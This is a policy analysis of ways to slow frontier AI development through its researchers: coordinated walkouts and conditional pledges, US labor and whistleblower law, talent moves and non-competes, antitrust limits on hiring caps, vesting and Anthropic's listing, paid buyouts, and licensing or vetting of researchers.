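Suppose each of 100 researchers will walk out once a certain number of colleagues have, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The researcher with threshold 0 walks out alone. The one with threshold 1 follows, which makes two, enough for the one with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have left.

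If the second researcher's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and everyone else's is unchanged, the first researcher still walks out, but everyone who remains needs to see at least two people outside before joining. Nobody follows, even though this group's opinions are almost identical to those of the group in which everybody walked out.

An observer who saw a single resignation might wrongly conclude that the other 99 researchers were content. It is also hard to predict a walkout from a survey of how worried people are, because the result can depend on whether one or two people leave early. If any one of the other 99 were willing to leave regardless of what others did, two people would be out. Both researchers with a threshold of 2, meaning they would leave once two others had, would then join them, and the walkout would again spread to everyone.

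People's thresholds for taking part depend on what they would risk. Of the 1,134 people who signed the July statement, 267 stayed anonymous, even though in many cases their chief executive or chief scientist had signed it too. Presumably far fewer would resign than signed, because losing a job can mean losing unvested shares or a work visa. Seeing colleagues fired will raise many people's thresholds further.

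An employer can also interfere directly. Turner expected that Google could easily break up a group of senior people threatening to resign together by offering some of them retention bonuses of perhaps $15 million. If a few accepted, the rest would no longer know who was still committed. This was one reason to rely on Dean alone.

Researchers need to know what their colleagues think, and that their colleagues know this about each other too. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that the statement helped establish "common knowledge" of a possible need to coordinate. A public list of signatures can make opinions common knowledge, but it is much weaker evidence of who would stop work, because signers didn't have to promise to do so.

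The threshold model leaves out the temptation to free-ride. If enough colleagues strike to slow a dangerous project, a researcher who keeps working gets the same safety benefit and keeps a salary. Companies have the same problem with each other. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July statement that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

### The conditional pledge

A proposal published online in May 2026 was meant to remove the need for anyone to go first. Researchers at frontier AI companies would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months, but only if enough of their peers made the same promise. The proposal left K open until a survey could establish what conditions researchers would accept. The idea came partly from biologists' voluntary halt to work on mirror life. The author asked for feedback but could not lead the project.

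In Granovetter's model, a conditional pledge can turn a one-person walkout into a full halt without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose everyone in the group where only one researcher walks out is asked to sign a pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. Each signer would then be acting with at least 49 others, which is enough for everyone with a threshold of 49 or less. Exactly 50 people meet that condition, so the pledge takes effect and they stop work together. The researcher with a threshold of 50 then joins them, and the halt spreads to all 100.

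But exactly 50 people would accept a trigger of 50, so the pledge would fail if even one of them were ill or undecided. The same is true of any trigger from 3 to 100 in this group. In a real group, some triggers might attract more signers than required. To find one, the organizers would need a good idea of people's thresholds, which would require many people to answer the survey honestly.

Under the proposal, signers could stop by taking a vacation or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and doing only safety research. A partial halt would cause only a short delay. If half the researchers stopped for three months, the delay would be about 26 days under the equal-weight model.

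*Anonymity and verification.* A website would publish a running count of signers at each company, so that they could see when the trigger was close. Labels such as "Org. A" would protect their anonymity. But someone has to confirm that each signer works at a frontier AI company, and the author knew of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. A manager could sign up to inflate the count, and a leak would give employers a list of people prepared to strike. The labels also hide which companies are missing, which a signer would want to know before giving up months of work.

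If employees promised anonymously to stop work, their anonymity would protect them only until the halt began. Managers would then see who had stopped, but nobody could tell which of the people still working had broken a promise.

Public pledges can be weak too. More than 5,000 people signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, including Dean and Hassabis, who both stayed at Google after it signed the Pentagon contract. Turner considers their staying a breach of the pledge. Dean and Hassabis could reply that supplying a general-purpose model isn't the same as supporting such weapons. People could also dispute what counts as breaking a pledge to stop "AI model advancement", because much safety research also makes models more useful.

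The author's list of frontier AI companies included two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and five American ones. Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs, and the author did not know whether Western researchers would take part without them. One reader estimated that the companies least likely to join were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long halt would need people from xAI as well. A shorter halt could work without every company but would achieve less.

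According to the proposal, the pledge would be useful even if it never took effect. A high number of signatures would be stronger evidence of concern than an open letter, and a low number would suggest that governments can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. But a low number would be hard to interpret, because researchers who are worried about AI might still not sign if they were more worried about the website.

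### What US law protects

Most American employees work at will, which means an employer can fire them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The main exception for collective action is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that it protected seven nonunion workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

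Whether the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who protest depends on what they are protesting about. It clearly covers protests about pay, hours and their own safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that it can also cover appeals to legislators, but added that some causes have too little to do with employees' interests as employees to be protected. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, declined to protect two nursing home employees who had reported excessive heat to the state, because their concern was for the residents. A walkout over the danger that AI poses to the public could go unprotected for the same reason. Researchers would have a better case if they also demanded something about their own work, such as protection from retaliation when they report a hazard.

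Legal protection also depends on the form of the refusal. Employees who stop work completely may be protected as strikers, but those who stay and turn down some of their assignments generally lose the act's protection. This is a problem for the conditional pledge, because coming to work and doing only safety research is legally one of the riskiest options, though it may look like the mildest. An employer may permanently replace even lawful strikers if they strike over economic demands, although they have a claim to later vacancies.

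The act also excludes independent contractors and supervisors. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct other employees, among other powers. Many people who lead training runs probably qualify as supervisors. The researchers who are hardest to replace may therefore have the least legal protection.

Whistleblower law protects employees only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. Since Anthropic's public offering in November 2026, the Act has covered Anthropic employees who report that the company misled investors about a risk, if they reasonably believe it did. It doesn't protect an employee who thinks the company has described the danger accurately but should stop anyway.

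California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. The act covers reports to recipients including the state attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company, but it does not list social media or private evaluators such as METR. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

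Contracts can keep people from speaking out when no law protects them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to agree never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the press reported on it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which US senators introduced in 2025, would protect people who report serious AI dangers even when the company has broken no law, and would bar employers from using contracts to waive that protection.

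A right to report a danger is different from a right to refuse to work on it. California law protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity. Training a more capable model is generally legal, so a researcher who refuses to do it for reasons of conscience can usually be fired.

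## Moves between companies and the effect of pay

A frontier researcher who quits one company can usually find a job at another. This makes it easier to stand up to an employer, but it also means most departures move research to another company without reducing the total.

### Who has moved, and why

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by hiring their people. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) cites reports that Meta offered leading researchers packages worth $200 million to $500 million. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) counts thirteen researchers who joined Meta from other frontier companies in June alone, including all three people in OpenAI's Zurich office. Axios reports that several of the recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. In October Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division but spared the small group where most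 of the new recruits worked.

Even a very large payment may not keep a researcher for long. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology, in a deal that also brought back Noam Shazeer. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, in June 2026. Within days John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Google's shares fell more than 5 percent the following Monday. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the drop to the two departures. A one-day drop reflects investors' fears and may overstate Google's loss.

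Startups have also struggled to keep their founders. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. She said being a co-founder was affecting her health, and days later The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Another co-founder, Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and moved to Google DeepMind in August.

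Pay only partly explains why researchers move between companies. Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubts that Jumper would have left Google without a better scientific opportunity. If many researchers think this way, a company that slowed its research for safety could lose people to faster rivals, however well it paid them.

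### What the counts of moves include

Two public tallies of researcher moves from the same website disagree, even though both cover January 2025 to August 28, 2026. Software compiled each one from thousands of web pages in under ten minutes.

The first count has 41 moves, 24 of them to Meta. It covers direct moves among seven American and British employers, and counts a person twice if they moved twice. It leaves out people who started companies, people who came from outside the seven, and moves that the press reported without a month. The second count, from Keenable's *OpenAI supplied over half of every lab-to-lab researcher move* (2026), has 31 moves. It includes only named technical staff, but also covers Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent. The counts are close for 2026, at 14 and 15 moves. For 2025, when Meta was hiring most heavily, the first has 27 and the second has 16.

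Both tallies miss moves that the press didn't report. The first lists only two arrivals at Anthropic in 2025. But Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, used data from the investment firm SignalFire to report that Anthropic was winning a one-sided contest for engineers. SignalFire's figures cover engineers in general, few of whom make the news when they change jobs. The press tallies are useful for following well-known people, but they can't show what share of frontier researchers move each year. They also exclude, by design, anyone who left frontier work altogether.

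*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves by AI workers between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. The 10 percent of companies that hired the most AI workers received 56 percent of them in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. Hiring became more concentrated, but the leading companies kept changing. In the United States, about 73 percent of the companies most central to the network of AI workers' moves were still in that group a year later, compared with about 91 percent in the network of other workers' moves.

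These data exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded. The study also identifies AI jobs from keywords, so most of the workers are not frontier researchers. If hiring at the frontier follows the same pattern, a regulator could reach most new hires through a few companies but would need to update its list of companies often.

Researchers also take know-how with them when they change companies. Wang and colleagues studied about 16,000 US companies and found that a company became more productive when it hired AI workers from other companies that had invested in AI. The gains were two to three times those from hiring other information technology workers, but they came mainly from hiring people whose previous employers had few layers of management and often ran rapid experiments. Many frontier AI companies probably resemble those employers. A safety-minded company that trains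 excellent researchers may therefore make its less careful rivals more productive when those researchers leave.

### Non-competes, notice periods and trade secrets

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving a job. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, has refused to enforce almost all of them since 1872. Since 2024, its law has also covered clauses signed in other states and let workers sue employers who try to enforce a non-compete. The main exception is for people who sell a business, so a company that buys a startup outright can stop the founders from competing with it, but not the ordinary staff.

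British employers have more control. Courts there enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. Contracts for senior staff often require several months' notice, and the employer can make the person spend it at home on full pay, known as garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some staff in Britain away from rivals for six months, and some senior people for a year. In 2023 the government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, and in 2025 it consulted on further options, including a ban.

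Half-year non-compete clauses probably slow the spread of ideas, because six months is a long time in this field. In *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2023) estimated the effects of non-competes by using changes that US states made to their rules at different times. They found that stronger enforcement reduced innovation, especially the most novel kind, and they think the likely reason is that less knowledge passed between companies. Non-competes would give employers the power to hold researchers back and make it harder for researchers to quit in protest and keep working in the field, even though someone who wanted to slow AI could see the drop in innovation as an argument for them.

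Trade secret law applies everywhere in the United States, but it protects particular information and leaves people free to change jobs. It bars an engineer from taking source code or unpublished results to a new employer. In the best-known case, Google's self-driving car company accused a former engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he joined Uber. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, and the engineer later pleaded guilty to a crime. Such suits may now be spreading to AI hiring. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple workers, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates, according to Axios.

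Under the federal statute, a court may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what they know. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that researchers therefore take their general methods and judgment with them, regardless of contract.

### Why companies cannot agree to limit hiring or pay

US antitrust law forbids frontier AI companies from agreeing to stop recruiting from one another, freeze hiring or cap salaries, even as a way to slow down together.

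In the mid-2000s Apple, Google, Adobe, Intel and other technology companies agreed not to approach each other's employees with job offers. The Department of Justice sued six of them in 2010, and they settled by promising to stop. About 64,000 workers then sued for lost wages. Apple, Google, Adobe and Intel settled for $415 million, which a judge approved in 2015. The government has since said it may prosecute such agreements as crimes unless they are part of a wider joint project, and individuals can go to prison.

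Even preparing a pay cap could be legally risky. In a 1994 case that PYMNTS describes, the government challenged Utah health care employers for sharing unpublished information about nurses' wages. AI companies that compared their salaries to choose a cap could face the same complaint.

Companies that agreed to limit hiring because they considered competition in AI dangerous probably could not use that motive as a legal defense. Their argument would be much like one the Supreme Court rejected in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low prices would lead to unsafe structures. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that this was a question for Congress.

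There are several lawful ways to get a similar result:

- A company can cap its own pay or hiring if it decides alone, though it may lose staff to companies that don't.
- Congress can pass an exemption. In 2004 it protected the system that matches new doctors with hospitals, after doctors sued over its effect on their pay.
- A government can order a limit itself, so that companies are obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.
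- Employers can negotiate a cap with a union. American sports leagues limit team payrolls this way, but few frontier researchers belong to a union.

Only the first option needs no outside help, and Anthropic seems unwilling to rely on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

Antitrust law gives employees more freedom to coordinate than it gives their employers. Lemley (2026) recalls in *The Implications of Labor Antitrust for Merger Enforcement* that the law once treated unions mostly as cartels to punish. Congress has since exempted most joint action by workers over their own jobs, so a group of researchers could agree to stop work where their companies could not agree to stop hiring. The exemption may not apply if employers join the plan, so executives who want a conditional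 pledge to succeed should be careful about helping to organize it.

An exemption for pay caps alone might achieve little. *Defensive Hiring* estimates that in the United States between 1996 and 2019, a 10 percent rise in pay increased the number of researchers by only about 0.7 percent. At that rate, even halving everyone's pay would reduce the number by about 5 percent. The estimate covers researchers in general, and frontier researchers could move to uncapped companies abroad. A limit on hiring would do more to slow research.

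Employers' existing power over pay has a similar effect. *Does Monopsony Matter for Innovation?* (Lehr, 2026) estimates that employers reduce US economic growth by 0.12 percentage points a year by hiring fewer inventors to hold down their pay.

### How pay holds people and frees them

Much of a frontier researcher's pay comes as shares that vest over several years. Suppose a company grants a researcher shares worth $8 million, and a quarter of them vest each year. After two years, the researcher owns half the shares and would forfeit the other half by leaving. If the share price has risen fivefold, each half is worth $20 million. The researcher can then more easily afford to leave, but would give up $20 million by doing so.

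Vesting discourages resigning in protest more than moving to a rival. A rival can offer a signing bonus to replace the lost shares, but nobody normally compensates a researcher who leaves the industry on principle. Jacob Coxon, for example, resigned two months before his shares would have vested.

Google has tried to keep its best AI researchers by giving some of them stock awards that vest faster than usual, which Kahn presents as a response to offers from Meta. Faster vesting makes an award more attractive, but it also shortens the time during which the award gives researchers a reason to stay. Kahn thinks Shazeer and Jumper probably both had such awards when they left.

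Few researchers seem to stop working after becoming very rich. Shazeer is thought to have earned hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, and then took another job in the same field. Someone that rich can afford to refuse almost any task, so researchers who keep working probably do so because they want to.

### What Anthropic's listing changes

Until November 2026, Anthropic's employees held most of their wealth in shares they could not easily sell. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that some had sold part of their holdings privately. After the listing, anyone with vested shares and permission to sell could do so on a public exchange.

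That permission comes in stages, under lock-up agreements. From the first day of trading, current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors, other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $26 billion. Divided equally among Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September, that would be almost $5 million each. The real amounts are very unequal, and former staff own some of the shares.

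This first release was limited to a tenth of the group's locked-up holdings, according to a November 10 filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). All of the group's holdings, including some that have not vested, would therefore be worth about $260 billion at the offer price. Employees and other investors can sell up to 303 million more shares on December 15, with further releases on January 5, January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion shares come out of lock-up after Anthropic reports its annual results.

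Employees can leave during a lock-up, which only restricts selling. Someone could resign in December, keep their vested shares and sell them in February. The listing therefore gives long-serving researchers much more freedom to quit, including those who would be hardest to replace. Newer staff gain less. Many technology companies let no shares vest in the first year. If Anthropic does the same, and its median employee has been there for only about nine months, more than half of its staff would lose their entire main award by leaving now.

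The listing also gives employees new reasons for caution. A public warning about the company's models could lower the value of their own and their colleagues' shares within minutes. Securities law bars employees from trading on important information the company has not published, which the people closest to its strongest unreleased models may often have. These people could hold valuable shares that they are unable to sell for long periods.

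Resignations in the spring of 2027 will be the first good test, because many employees will have had several chances to sell shares by then. If experienced researchers leave in large numbers, the effect on the labor supply for frontier work will depend on whether they retire, start companies or join OpenAI. Only retirement would clearly reduce it.

### Hiring researchers to keep them from rivals

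Companies may also pay to keep researchers they have little use for from joining rivals. Suppose a researcher would earn a rival $20 million, but the added competition would cost the leading company $50 million in profit. The rival could not profitably offer more than $20 million, while the leading company would gain by paying anything up to $50 million to keep the researcher, even if it had no work for them.

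In 2025, the economists Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian built a formal model of this kind of hoarding and tested it on software companies, using a Supreme Court decision that weakened software patents. When patents protect ideas less well, a company has more reason to keep the people who have the ideas. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (Choo, 2026) recounts that the affected companies' net hiring rose by 0.31 percentage points a month after the decision, mainly because fewer people left. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such employees would have about 38 more after a year than it otherwise would.

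Wu and Qian recommend limits on garden leave and narrower non-competes for researchers whose work received public funding. They also want institutions to press companies to keep their best researchers at work.

*Gotta Catch ’Em All*, a critique on the International Center for Law and Economics' blog, Truth on the Market, accepts that the companies kept more skilled staff. But it argues that the idle researchers and lost discoveries come from the model's assumptions, because the data do not show what anyone was working on. Ordinary good management could produce the same pattern, since a company that can no longer rely on patents may need its experts more and give them plenty to do.

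This criticism is largely right about what the test can show. Choo independently reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the court decision may have changed how profitable the companies' own projects were. A researcher who seems idle may also be waiting for equipment or for a project to become feasible. Determining whether a company is hoarding researchers or waiting to use them would require records of budgets and project assignments, which companies do not publish.

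Other research makes hoarding plausible but does not prove it. *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone* (2023), by Ufuk Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag, found that inventors who joined an established company earned 12.6 percent more than those who joined a young one, while their innovative output fell by 6 to 11 percent. But some may have chosen an established company because they wanted a quieter job. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models companies that buy startups to keep their teams away from rivals, and predicts sharper swings between hiring and firing. Meta's recruitment and layoffs in 2025 look like such a swing, but it laid off mostly long-standing staff and kept its star recruits at work.

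Commissioner Mark Meador of the FTC, one of the two US federal competition agencies, warned in a speech published by the agency that large companies may hire startup teams to deny them to rivals. An article in ProMarket argues that an AI startup's ability to compete depends mostly on its team, so a company that hires the whole team has in effect bought a competitor and should face the same scrutiny as it would for an acquisition.

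Hoarding would slow AI development without anyone intending it, and stopping it could speed development up. People who want slower progress and people who want more competition may therefore disagree about garden leave even if they accept the same evidence.

### Paying researchers to stop

Garden leave shows that researchers will accept pay to stay away from work for a year. A government or a group of donors could try the same thing on a much larger scale. If they paid 1,000 frontier researchers an assumed $3 million each to stop for a year, the cost would be

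1,000 × $3 million = $3 billion.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. The buyout would cost about 0.4 percent of that. Some of the $740 billion will go to things other than AI, but the buyout is small enough by comparison that a rich government could easily afford it.

Making the researchers keep their promise would be harder. In California, a contract that stops someone from practicing their profession is generally void, even if they accepted money for it. The payer could instead pay monthly and stop if the researcher went back. It could also employ the researchers full time on something else, as Western governments did when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

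Employers would try to keep the 1,000 researchers by making counter-offers. If a researcher's work was worth $10 million a year to a company, it could offer a bonus that made the $3 million unattractive. A buyout at $10 million each would cost $10 billion, and one at $50 million each would cost $50 billion, or nearly 7 percent of the planned investment. If whoever was funding the buyout was outbid, the researchers would continue their work at higher pay.

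A flat buyout would appeal most to researchers who earn less than the amount on offer and have few unvested shares to lose. They are probably easier to replace than average. The buyout would also suffer from adverse selection, because researchers who worry about the dangers of AI would be more willing to accept it.

*New entrants.* Companies would promote junior staff and hire from universities and other fields. Pay has only a weak effect on the total number of researchers, but frontier AI companies need only a small part of that total. Anthropic already hires many people from outside machine learning. If the program ran every year, people might join frontier companies in order to qualify. Limiting eligibility to those employed before the program was announced would prevent this the first time, but not if people expected the program to be repeated.

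Some researchers would have left anyway to retire, study or start a company outside AI. They would be the first to sign up because they would give up the least.

The combined effect can be large. Suppose there are 5,000 frontier researchers, that 250 of the 1,000 who accept would have left anyway, and that employers would have replaced those 250 in the normal course of business. Suppose too that employers quickly replace half of the other 750 with people who are equally good. The production function from earlier, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights on researchers and computing power, gives these delays:

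| Assumption | Researchers missing for the year | Delay to research |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who accepts is a real loss | 1,000 | 39 days |
| 250 would have left anyway | 750 | 28 days |
| Employers also replace half of the rest | 375 | 14 days |

The $3 billion would then buy a two-week delay, at more than $200 million a day. The delay would be shorter if AI systems could do some of the departed researchers' work, and longer if the buyout attracted the best researchers.

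A payer could target the top researchers by spending the whole $3 billion on 60 people who lead training runs, at $50 million each. But companies will try hardest to keep these people, and Meta's largest reported offers were up to ten times as much per person.

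## Licensing and vetting individual researchers

A company can outbid a government that pays researchers to stop, but it can't use higher salaries to exempt them from a law restricting who may do the work. Governments license doctors and engineers, vet people who handle nuclear weapons or dangerous germs, and forbid some kinds of research altogether. They could apply any of these measures to frontier AI researchers.

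### How a professional license works

A professional license has four parts, which the rules for engineers in Texas illustrate:

- Scope of practice: the law reserves certain work for license holders. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Engineering Practice Act* reserves any service or creative work that takes engineering education, training and experience to do adequately.
- Entry requirements: candidates usually need an approved degree, several years of supervised work and passes in standard exams.
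- A duty to the public: safety comes before the employer's instructions. Texas engineers whose judgment is overruled, at a risk to the public, must inform their employer and the proper authorities as appropriate, according to the training provider PDHonline.
- Discipline: a board can suspend or revoke the license, which can end a career, whereas a dismissal ends only a job.

An employer can replace a worker who refuses to do something with someone who will. Requiring a license for the work addresses this weakness of refusal, because the replacement also needs a license and owes the public the same duty. The National Society of Professional Engineers wants someone in every chain of engineering decisions to have "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations" (*Licensure Exemptions*, 2023).

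### Sharma's proposal for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the people who build AI. Sharma blames harmful AI on engineers who don't know how to build better systems or whose employers tell them not to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing and managing the disease, some within four weeks. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested them, but hospitals were already using some of the tools.

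Under Chinmayi Sharma's proposal, a federal board that included members of the public would decide what counts as AI engineering, set technical and ethical standards, and license engineers. Professional tribunals would discipline those who broke the standards, and injured people could sue for malpractice. Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* reports that a policy adviser mentioned the idea at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing.

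Sharma was writing about AI products in general, and the proposal fits frontier research less well. It would require a license to build commercial products but not to work in a research laboratory or on open-source projects. The comparison is to medicine, where a physician who studies new treatments in a laboratory isn't practicing. At a frontier AI company, the same training run both tests research ideas and produces a product. The company could have unlicensed researchers train a model and bring in licensed engineers only for the release. Work on a model for internal use, including one that automates AI research, might never require a license. To slow or steer the development of more capable models, the license requirement would have to cover large training runs whatever their purpose.

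The entry exam would be harder to design. Examiners could test whether a candidate understands statistics, computer security and evaluation design, but not whether the candidate knows how to make a much more capable model safe, because there is no agreed method. The legal scholar Bryan Choi doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard, partly because the field has no consensus on what the standard would be. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a profession can forbid the worst practices long before its standards are complete.

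That is a good answer for ordinary products, where failing to check the training data is a recognizable mistake. A frontier board could also write some useful minimum rules, such as bans on misreporting test results and on running AI agents without monitoring. But it would have little experience from which to write a standard of safe design. Doctors learn which treatments work from the results of treating millions of patients, while frontier AI companies train only a few large models a year, and the disasters that worry researchers most have not happened.

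Malpractice law could protect the practices that critics want to stop. Courts judge professionals by customary care, meaning what competent members of the same profession do. Sharma says this standard protects diligent engineers from juries who don't understand the work. But if every leading company trains more capable models as fast as it can, that pace is customary, and an engineer who keeps to it has met the standard.

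The duty to the public fits frontier work better. In 1981 a walkway collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. An engineer had approved an unsafe change by telephone, assuming that someone else would check it. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives an AI product final approval responsible for all of it, from the choice of data to the safety tests. A few people make the main decisions on a frontier model, so a board could identify them.

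A license is less certain to protect researchers who refuse to work. Grace Pierce, a physician at a drug company, objected in the 1970s to developing a children's medicine that contained saccharin. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but ruled against her because the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research. It warned of chaos if individual doctors could decide by conscience whether a project should continue. An AI oath to "do no harm" would probably fail in the same way. A specific rule, such as a ban on starting a training run before an outside audit, would give a researcher a much better case.

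A licensing board would need evidence to discipline researchers, and AI companies hold nearly all of it. The board would therefore need access to training logs and internal messages. It would also need money to hire enough staff. Sharma concedes that state medical boards have too few staff to monitor doctors properly.

### The attempt to license software engineers

The United States has already tried licensing people who write software. In June 1998 the Texas engineering board recognized software engineering as a discipline it could license, hoping to improve education and practice. It asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help define an exam.

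The ACM decided in May 1999 that licensing software engineers was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 it withdrew from its joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee had become too closely tied to licensing. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, explained that candidates would have to pass the general engineering exams, which cover subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. The ACM mainly worried that the public would take a license as a guarantee that its holder could build dependable software, when the field did not yet know enough to offer that guarantee.

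Some members of an ACM panel hoped that licensing would itself make the field mature, as Sharma also argues. According to Communications of the ACM, most of the panel thought ACM's involvement would give people false assurance that engineers knew how to keep the public safe. The same danger exists in frontier AI, where a company could cite its licensed staff as evidence that a model was safe.

In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, published in Communications of the ACM, two Rice professors looked back on the Texas licensing experiment four years later. They had opposed licensing from the start, and found that it had practically no effect, good or bad. No student had asked them about it. Civil engineers often sell their services directly to governments and the public, who need help telling a professional from a fraud, but companies develop most software and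 can judge their own staff.

Texas law also gave those staff no reason to apply. The Texas Engineering Practice Act exempts employees who research, develop or design their own company's products, and the Texas Legislature included software in that exemption. According to NSPE's *Professional Licensing Exemptions*, 53 US states and territories have some form of exemption. NSPE wants to abolish these exemptions, but a committee of ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, supported the one for industry (ASME 2014). The committee was willing to reconsider if most states made it easier for engineers to use a license from elsewhere.

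A national licensing exam in software engineering followed anyway. Ten licensing boards wrote in support of it, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*, and candidates could take it from 2013. After five sittings, only 81 people had taken it. NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams, withdrew it after April 2019.

This history shows that few software engineers will seek a license they don't need, but it is much weaker evidence about a compulsory one. A law aimed at frontier researchers would have to cover work inside companies, which engineering boards have mostly not regulated. The Texas board has an unused power to require that a licensed engineer design and seal certain products if public safety demands it, and on its face that power extends to software. But it covers only products that the public uses or receives, so it would not apply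 to a model that stays inside the company.

### How licensing affects the number of workers

In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, Blair and Chung (2018) measured how licensing affects labor supply in the US by comparing counties on either side of a state border, where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbor did not. Such counties have similar economies, so a difference in how many people do the job is more likely to come from the license. Using survey data from 2015, they counted an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half of its workers there reported having a license. Licensing reduced the number of workers by an average of 17 to 27 percent.

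*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) reached a similar result with a different method. It tested whether an occupation employed fewer people in states that licensed it, adjusting for how common the occupation was nationally and for general differences between states. Licensing all of an occupation's workers, rather than none, cut employment by 29 percent, raised wages by 15 percent and raised hours per worker by 3 percent. People entered the occupation later because they had to train first, and higher wages made up for only about 60 percent of the cost of that training.

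If licensing reduced the number of frontier researchers by 17 to 29 percent, research output would fall by 9 to 16 percent under the earlier production function with equal weights and an elasticity of 1. The true effect would probably be smaller. The 17 to 29 percent range comes from occupations that only some states license, such as dental assistants, opticians and security guards. Someone who finds a dental assistant's license too expensive can take another job at similar pay. A year of training would deter few people from a job that pays a million dollars, and frontier companies need only a few thousand researchers from a much larger pool. Kleiner and Soltas say their main results don't apply to doctors and lawyers, whom every state licenses.

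Licensing would probably also be slow to reduce the number of researchers, because new licensing laws often exempt people already in the occupation. The number then falls only as those people leave and fewer replace them. That could take many years, by which time AI systems may be doing most of the research. A government that wanted a quick reduction would have to cap the number of licenses or make current researchers qualify again.

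Kleiner and Soltas estimate that licensing reduces an occupation's value to workers and customers by about 12 percent. This is weak evidence against licensing AI researchers, because the calculation leaves out harm to third parties, and preventing that harm would be the main purpose of an AI license.

### Vetting people for access

Governments can also leave the profession open and restrict who has access to the dangerous object. The US Department of Defense has run a Personnel Reliability Program since the 1960s for people who work with nuclear weapons or the systems that launch them. Before someone starts, an official reviews their background investigation, medical history and work record. The checks continue while they hold the job, and they and their colleagues must report problems such as heavy drinking or severe stress. In the mid-1970s about 120,000 people were in the program, and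 roughly 5,000 a year lost their certification. A separate rule forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon.

American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens have a similar system. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress required each laboratory to register and the FBI to check everyone with access. The law excludes people with serious criminal records, users of illegal drugs and some foreign nationals, among others. Since 2012, laboratories holding the riskiest of these pathogens have also had to judge whether each person with access is suitable and keep monitoring them.

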